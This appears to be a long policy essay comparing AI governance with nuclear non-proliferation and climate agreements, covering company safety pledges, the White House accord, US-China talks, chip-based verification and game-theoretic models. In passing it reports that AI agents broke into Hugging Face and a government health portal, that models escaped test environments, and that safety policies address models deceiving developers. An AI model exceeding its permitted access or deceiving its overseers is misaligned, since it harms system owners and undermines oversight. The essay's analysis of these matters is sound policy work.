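The closest equivalent in AI to national climate plans is a set of company pledges. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The policy had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

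That last promise is stronger than anything in the Paris Agreement. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments carry no penalty.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that shows who had published a policy by March 2025, about a month after the deadline.

| Policy by March 2025 | Original signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
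| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 9 |
| Draft only | xAI | 1 |
| None | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Ten of the sixteen companies (63%) had produced at least a draft policy. By comparison, only about 30% of governments had submitted their 2035 climate plans seven months after the deadline. But a company policy is easier to write than a national climate plan, and several of these companies already had a policy before the Seoul summit.

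The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the companies more strictly in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of their promise. A majority of sixteen is at least nine, so the two assessments together imply that at least three companies that had published something still fell short. The test is demanding, because one missing component puts a company with a detailed policy in the same group as a company with none. The Midas Project also found strengths in many policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which dealt specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the danger of models deceiving their developers.

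The tracker assesses documents, so it can't show whether a company follows its policy. A dispute over Google illustrates the problem. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had tested the model properly, and no committee or court had the job of deciding who was right.

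xAI had promised a final policy within three months of its draft, but it missed that deadline as well and published the policy in August 2025. By December 2025, only Nvidia had joined the list since March, and it had signed the commitments after the original sixteen companies. None of the six companies in the bottom row had joined the list.

### Promises that became conditional

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

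Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further ten months later. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a "significant lead" over its competitors. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, along with safety roadmaps that it treats more as public goals than as firm commitments.

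Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping the company's model training while its competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company added that safety tests often do not clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

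Chris Painter, an AI policy researcher who had seen an early draft, welcomed the reports but worried that losing clear thresholds could let danger grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics object that a promise to stop matters most when stopping requires a sacrifice.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on, just as a state that pays alone in the ten-state example loses 3. But this was equally true when the company made the promise in 2023, and it was easy to predict that competition would increase. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the company's Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. That promise made no exception for what competitors do.

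It can be reasonable to make a pledge conditional on what others do. In the climate talks of 2009, the European Union promised a 20% cut in emissions and offered 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. But Anthropic's condition makes its pledge ineffective in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If three companies are within two months of one another, and each has promised to pause only if it leads by six months, none of them has to pause. If each had instead promised to pause whenever the other two did, all three could stop together. They would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped, which raises the inspection problems described in the previous section.

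Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each country's new climate plan is expected to go beyond its last one. Neither the Seoul commitments nor any company's policy is subject to such a rule. Anthropic could change its policy by editing its own document, whereas a government must give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement. A rule against weakening would have made the change a clear breach. It might also have made the original promise weaker, since a company that could never lower its commitments would have good reason to set them low at the start, as India has done with its emissions target.

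A duty to explain is more realistic. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may weaken its policy, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The fine is small for companies of this size, but the law makes a voluntary pledge enforceable, roughly as the German constitutional court did with a climate target.

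### What governments have agreed

Governments' own agreements on AI offer less to enforce.

| Agreement | Legal force | Who can check compliance | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | None | Nobody in particular | Criticism |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | A conference of members, using their own reports | Criticism |
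| White House accord, September 2026 | None | The company's own staff, its board and an auditor it hires | None in the accord |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | None | Each government, by its own means | The other side may stop cooperating |

The declaration at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris (which is unrelated to the climate agreement) called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The declaration's vague terms failed to bring in the United States, the country with the most advanced AI companies, although advocates of starting with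 wide membership assume that such terms will attract everyone.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, but Villalobos and Maas consider most of its duties redundant with existing international rules. They also list exceptions for national security, defence, private companies and work on systems that nobody has yet deployed. Each government must address the risks from private AI but can decide whether to apply the convention's own rules to companies. Even so, private companies build nearly all frontier models, and a company trains a model before deploying it, so the convention barely covers the activities that MIRI wants to control.

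Its membership will probably stay limited. A country that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if all the members agree. Villalobos and Maas compare the treaty with the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India declined to sign, partly because it had no role in writing it. According to Harvard International Review, some scholars think China avoids such treaties because it wants to help write the rules. The United States signed in 2024, but the Senate had not approved the treaty by February 2025, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in seeking approval.

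### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use to prevent behaviour such as hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor reviews it, and a board committee supervises the other three layers.

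Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. It originally lacked dates, too. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

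- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place.
- By the same day, it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The last item is worded like the Paris Agreement, so a company whose committee has not met by February can say that it aimed to. But these dates improve on the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised a document and nothing like an audit. In January, outsiders will at least be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor.

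They may learn less from the audits. Listed companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but the law sets the standards for those audits and a regulator supervises the auditors. The accord provides for neither. An auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient, and the reported terms give the government no power to act on a bad audit.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February. But Trump has praised the accord as self-policing, which makes early legislation unlikely.

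### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither sets a limit on AI development. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the talks should help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

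On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes a promise to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then one that covers only major operations. The difference is large because the narrower promise would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small operation. In Xi's version, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), AI must always remain under human control.

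Neither side could easily check such a promise. An inspector who examined a weapon could not tell whether an officer would make the decision in wartime, and an army could remove the human step with a software update. The promise builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear promise is easier to believe, since neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine.

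The incident channel could be more useful, because both governments would want to know quickly about an accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent incidents of the kind that might lead them to use it. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack unless Washington explained what had happened.

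Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also stay silent about an incident that revealed a secret project or a weakness in its defences. The other government would often find out anyway if the damage was on its own territory, but it could not know about a near miss inside a laboratory.

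Competition limits how much further the United States and China will go. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

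## Where the comparisons with AI hold and where they fail

A government or company that broke an AI agreement would have different things to gain and lose from one that defected from either treaty.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a defector gains | A weapon that deters attack | The money it would have spent on cutting emissions | A more capable system, and perhaps a lasting lead |
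| Who bears the harm | Mostly neighbours and rivals | Everyone, with a small share for the defector | Rivals and the public, possibly the defector too |
| How visible defection is | Hidden until inspectors, spies or informants expose it | Mostly public within a few years | Big data centres are visible, but their computations are not |
| How long it takes to pay off | Years, often more than a decade | No time at all | Days to months for a large training run |
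| Who can punish it | The Security Council if no permanent member objects, or a powerful state acting alone | Voters, courts and trading partners | Chip suppliers and rival powers |

The gains from defecting from an AI agreement are more like those from defecting from the Non-Proliferation Treaty than from the Paris Agreement. But a bomb takes years to build, while a large training run can finish before a committee meets to discuss it. The comparison also depends on how powerful AI becomes, which nobody knows.

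Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is software, that private companies build it, and that it changes too fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even between very different technologies. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from approaches that failed, and find it easier to discuss an ambitious proposal that has a precedent. This defence is fair, but a past failure is a warning only if its cause could recur. China protected North Korea in the Security Council for reasons unrelated to the physics of plutonium, so an AI agreement could fail in the same way. The success of cameras and seals, however, depended on the physics, because they work best on material that sits idle.

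### Copied models and scarce chips

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argued that nuclear materials are far easier to track than the components of an AI system. Anyone who has a model can copy, transfer and adapt it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), co-written by Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, goes further and argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium.

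Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for inspection because they are physical objects and few companies dominate their supply. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC and ASML dominate their manufacture. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker concluded that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than checking nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

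AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and that Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. On this view, export controls delay the spread of a technology but cannot stop it.

That is probably true, but nuclear controls also mostly delayed weapons programs. The contrast with uranium is also exaggerated. Reactors produce plutonium, and Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate ore. The scarce item was enrichment equipment, which, like chips, skilled people make in factories. And a joint agreement between the United States and China would depend on both governments knowing where the chips are, not on keeping chips from China.

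Copying is the harder problem. Secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, expects the key ideas behind advanced AI to leak at a similar rate. But the Soviet government still had to produce plutonium after its spies stole a bomb design, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

Someone who stole an AI model would still need chips to run it, and many chips to run thousands of copies at once. Controlling chips therefore limits what the thief can do, though it cannot recover the model.

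*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip's owner has used it. As one of several safeguards, inspectors would thoroughly test perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If a thousand devices were sabotaged, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. This makes the test useful for enforcing rules on training, since breaking them would take many sabotaged devices. But stealing a powerful model might take only one, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

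### Would the cheat be a company or a state?

Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, but private companies lead AI development. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of those companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach the president, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors.

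Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks contrasts the US military, which tries to keep every warhead "safe, secure, and under positive control", with AI companies, whose business depends on spreading their models to customers quickly and widely. She quotes the Foreign Affairs essay, which says nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a general capability.

However, a treaty does not need companies to sign it. The NPT binds governments, which control their own exporters through national law. According to Digi24, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which only countries that regulated AI well enough at home could have powerful chips. A government that wanted the chips would then have a reason to supervise its companies.

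Governments have the power to do this, but may instead use it to penalise companies for restraint, as Washington did with Anthropic. After Anthropic lost a contract with the US Defense Department over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", a step that courts have found unlawful.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is convincing for public releases, because a government that secretly wanted a lead over its rivals would be unlikely to publish its best model. The danger of release therefore comes mainly from companies, which national law can regulate. The argument is less convincing for a race between countries, because a country that restrains its own companies while others develop AI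 quickly is in the same position that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

Private development makes cheating harder to attribute to a government. If inspectors found an illegal training run in a company's data centre, the government could claim not to have known, and the claim might be true. An agreement would have to hold the government responsible anyway, because otherwise governments would have a reason not to monitor their companies.

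### Civilian uses and the price of restraint

AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while almost every industry can use AI. A country that gave up advanced AI would be giving up something closer to electricity than to the one kind of weapon that non-nuclear-weapon states gave up.

But enrichment has civilian uses too, and the NPT's members agreed to inspect it rather than ban it. An AI agreement could likewise restrict only the largest training runs and leave ordinary use alone. Aarne and Petrie expect that consumer graphics chips could be exempt. Hatz reports that Hickey, who studied the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, recommends finding technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones before anyone has to inspect them.

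This answers most of the objection as long as the largest training runs are the main danger. If running existing models also became dangerous, the more intrusive inspections described earlier would extend to ordinary businesses and make restraint much more burdensome.

The AI Frontiers critique prefers product regulators and standards bodies as models, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are good models for medical software or self-driving vehicles. But an aircraft manufacturer has no reason to build an unsafe aircraft in secret, whereas a government that believed AI would give it a decisive advantage might well hide a training run. The critique calls superintelligence "ambiguous and unproven", and its preference for standards bodies is reasonable if superintelligence remains so.

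### Keeping a threshold up to date

Governments can revise a compute threshold as better algorithms make it less effective, but whether they would do so in time depends on what happens when they disagree.

Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each chip carries the current rules in its software, and the rules expire after perhaps three months. A group of major powers would all have to sign any new rules, but a majority of them could extend the old ones. If they did neither, the chips would stop working or switch to a very restricted mode, so everybody would lose something from the delay. When climate talks fail, by contrast, every government can carry on as before.

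If approval must be unanimous, the government most willing to take risks still decides how strict the rules become. In a group of three, two governments could also threaten to withhold an extension to force concessions from the third. A fallback mode that allowed most everyday uses would weaken that threat, but Aarne and Petrie say early versions of the technology probably could not include one.

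The threefold yearly fall in computing needs, described earlier, gives a way to compare treaty timetables with the pace of AI.

| Period | Length | Compute still needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| NPT withdrawal notice, or one cycle of chip rules | 3 months | 76% |
| Finke's proposed withdrawal notice | 4 months | 69% |
| Withdrawal notice under the Paris Agreement or MIRI's draft | 12 months | 33% |
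| From the Board's finding on Iran to its referral | 15 months | 25% |
| One cycle of national climate plans | 5 years | 0.4% |

A quarterly revision could keep up with that rate, but a five-year cycle would be too slow to be useful. The table understates the pace at the frontier because it leaves out the growing number of chips companies use.

It also understates the danger during a notice period. A departing state that already had 100,000 H100 chips would not have to wait for better algorithms. By the earlier estimates, it could complete a training run a hundred times larger than MIRI's cap in 12 days, or seven such runs in a row during the NPT's three-month notice period. Other governments would have to use that time to disable chips or prepare a response. If they spent it arguing, as the Security Council did over North Korea, the departing state might have the model it wanted before its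 withdrawal took legal effect.

### Is AI more like climate change?

Climate change depends on total emissions. If nine out of ten countries with equal emissions cut theirs, the world gets most of the benefit even if the tenth does nothing. Whether AI causes a disaster might instead depend on the least careful developer.

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a combined risk of 9.6%. Nine of them slow down and cut their own risk to 0.1%. The tenth sees a chance to get ahead, drops its precautions, and raises its risk to 10%. The combined risk is now 10.8%, higher than before the nine slowed down. A Paris-style agreement, in which each party chooses its own effort, is badly suited to a problem where one party can undo the efforts of the rest.

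The Paris Agreement's approach is better suited to AI harms that add up across many users, such as fraud or false information. A country that reduced these harms would help others even if some governments did nothing, and a late national plan would not be a catastrophe.

Climate policy is also a useful precedent for acting without a sudden shock. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that AI has had no moment like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Recent cases of models escaping their test environments worried officials in Washington, but these incidents were remote from most people's lives and have caused no large-scale damage so far. On this account, they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

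Yet almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, though it was weak, without a climate disaster comparable to Hiroshima. A shock may make governments listen, but it does not give rivals a common interest, and Hiroshima did not bring nuclear weapons under control. Soon after the bombing, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading, more than twenty years after Hiroshima.

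The essay also warns that admirers of the nuclear order overrate it. Superpower pressure stopped several programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. The essay credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This overstates their effect in Iraq, where the main secret programme grew after Israel bombed a reactor in 1981.

Luck played a part in the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the Foreign Affairs essay, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American naval forces. This is a weak objection to inspection, which did not yet exist in its NPT form and was never meant to prevent such accidents. The objection is stronger against proposals to keep the peace through threats, because they would also need some luck to work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, suggest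 that the great powers could deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each could attack the other's data centres.

### How a bigger prize shortens the delay

In the first section's model, restraint holds if

d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The table shows the longest tolerable detection delay, k, for different yearly payoffs from hidden cheating (T) and after the agreement's collapse (P). The yearly payoff under restraint, C, is 3 throughout, and the discount factor, d, is 0.9.

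| Payoff from hidden cheating (T) | P = −10 | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 years | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | None |
| 12 | 8.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year | None |
| 100 | 14 months | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | None |

A larger prize shortens the delay in every column except the last, where it cannot get any shorter. When P equals C, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, and d^k is below 1 for any delay. When P is greater than C, the right-hand side is above 1, so even immediate detection would not deter the state, because it would be better off after the collapse than it was inside the agreement.

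This could happen in AI if a short period of cheating produced a lead that rivals could never close. Daley (2026) reaches the same conclusion without algebra in *Proving the Negative*. If a large enough lead gives a country a lasting advantage, a country that expects to be ahead has no incentive to accept monitoring, no matter how good the inspectors are or how much the country behind would welcome it.

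The basic model treats P as fixed, but a lead in AI probably grows while the cheating stays hidden. Suppose T is 12 and P starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each year of undetected cheating. The tolerable delay falls from 1.9 years to one year. If P rises by 4 a year, the delay falls to just under five months. A nuclear programme differs because it gives its owner little advantage until the first bomb is ready.

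AI Frontiers points out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The critique offers this as a reason against nuclear-style agreements. In the model, however, it supports them, because a violation that yields a slightly better AI brings only a slightly higher T, and inspectors then have years to find it. If the gains from AI are that modest, though, governments also have less reason to want a strict agreement.

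The tolerable delay also depends on how much the parties give up by complying. If giving up some civilian uses of AI lowered C from 3 to 2, with T at 12 and P at 1, the tolerable delay would fall from 1.9 years to about 11 months. A narrow agreement is therefore easier to keep than a broad one, provided it still covers the dangerous activity.

### When holding back is the best choice

In the ten-state example, each state gained by not paying, no matter what the others did. The incentives change if reckless AI development could destroy the country that does it. Aarne and Petrie model this situation with two rival powers, each choosing whether to hold back or race.

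They set the value of mutual restraint at 1. Winning the race is worth V. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that strikes both sides. A race leads to catastrophe with probability r, and the first side to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability w. Neither side gains by defecting from an agreement as long as

V × (1 − r) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a side gains from defecting only if it expects to win at least 74% of the time. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie assume the chance would be higher without international coordination.

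With V at 1.5, r at 10% and a 65% chance that the first to defect wins, one side's payoffs look like this:

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| This side races | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Each side does better to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Holding back doesn't require a penalty for racing, but it does require trust. With these numbers, each side must think it at least 62% likely that the other will hold back. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, a likelihood of 18% is enough.

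A government's beliefs about the danger of AI matter a great deal, and it may think the danger is low. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth quotes Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI wins" and compares the race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Chicken rewards a player who seems too stubborn to swerve, so each side has a reason to look reckless.

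The comparison with the game of chicken works only if stopping helps the country that stops. A driver who swerves avoids the crash, but a country that stopped developing AI would still suffer if its rival lost control of an AI system. Stopping would help if it made the rival more careful, which it might, since a leader with no close competitor can take its time. Hatz notes that in Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

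The game also stops being a stag hunt if winning is valuable enough. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable figure for V, the value of winning, but acknowledge that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At V = 4, a state evenly matched with its rival would still prefer racing to restraint unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 50%.

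They wrongly state that restraint is stable whatever the first mover's chances if r is greater than 1/V. The threshold from their inequality is 1 − 1/V, which equals 1/V only when V is 2. If V is 4 and r is 30%, an agreement would count as safe under their rule, but a side with a 90% chance of winning would expect about 2.5 from racing and only 1 from restraint.

### Why a quick response could stabilise an agreement

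Aarne and Petrie argue that verification can make an AI agreement more stable because a state that defects will meet a quick response. Their special chips would block banned computations under a ruleset agreement, but would only report how people used them under a verification agreement.

Blocking can give a defector a larger head start than verification does, even though blocking looks safer. If one government secretly finds a way around the block, it can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked, and the rival may need a long time to unlock them. Under a verification agreement, the rival learns of the violation quickly and can use its own unrestricted chips at once. The smaller head start keeps w closer to 50%.

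The effect could be large. In the stag hunt above, cutting w from 65% to 55% lowers the trust each side needs from 62% to 21%.

This response also avoids two problems that weakened the NPT and would weaken a climate agreement. It needs no vote, so no permanent member of the Security Council can block it. The threat is also credible, because once one side races, the other does better by racing too. In the ten-state example, by contrast, nine states would have hurt themselves by ending their scheme to punish the tenth.

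The punishment for defection is still a race that might end in disaster. Because both sides would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, an agreement could unravel very suddenly. Aarne and Petrie observe that this extra danger might discourage defection, but it could only deter a government that recognises it.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The two sides are fairly evenly matched.** A government that is already far ahead begins with a higher w. Aarne and Petrie think that even a side with an 80% chance of winning might join, and that the weaker side could offer it concessions. With V at 1.5, the leader would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.
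- **Detection comes before a decisive advantage.** If a few hours of rule-breaking were enough to win, no response would be quick enough. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.
- **Losing is as bad as a catastrophe.** They admit that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit in the first example would drop to about 68%.
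- **The agreement removes the main dangers while it lasts.** Otherwise restraint is worth less than 1.
- **The monitored chips are most of the chips that matter.** A secret stock of ordinary ones would give a defector the head start that verification is supposed to prevent.
- **Both sides trust the hardware.** Existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for this.

The last of these would be hard to achieve between the United States and China. Observers have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and China would expect something similar in a chip. One remedy is to fit each device with two security processors, one from each side, and have it lock whenever their outputs differ. Neither side could then exploit a back door in its own processor without the other noticing. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the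 cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

A government could also claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and use them secretly. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence, the missing ones would stop working when their licences expired. But licensing gives somebody the power to switch chips off, and a defector might use that power to delay its rival's response.

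### What verification gives away

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have been useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

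Daley uses this episode to warn that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Access that reassures a rival may also reveal valuable secrets, but restricting that access leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating but also let them infer more from what they see, which gives the host a reason to show them less. Domestic opponents of an agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand more access.

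Aarne and Petrie's chips would reduce the conflict between assurance and secrecy for registered chips. The owner would choose which facts to prove and could refuse a request, and cryptography could confirm the size of a training run without exposing the method. Someone would still have to go inside a suspicious building to check for unregistered chips that it might contain.

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Both could keep developing AI without being surprised by the other. This could appeal to governments that doubt a small lead would last and fear having to catch up in an emergency. Like the 1963 treaty, it would leave a dangerous activity legal because the two sides could not agree to stop it. It could replace a cap on training only if the warnings persuaded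 both governments to slow down voluntarily.
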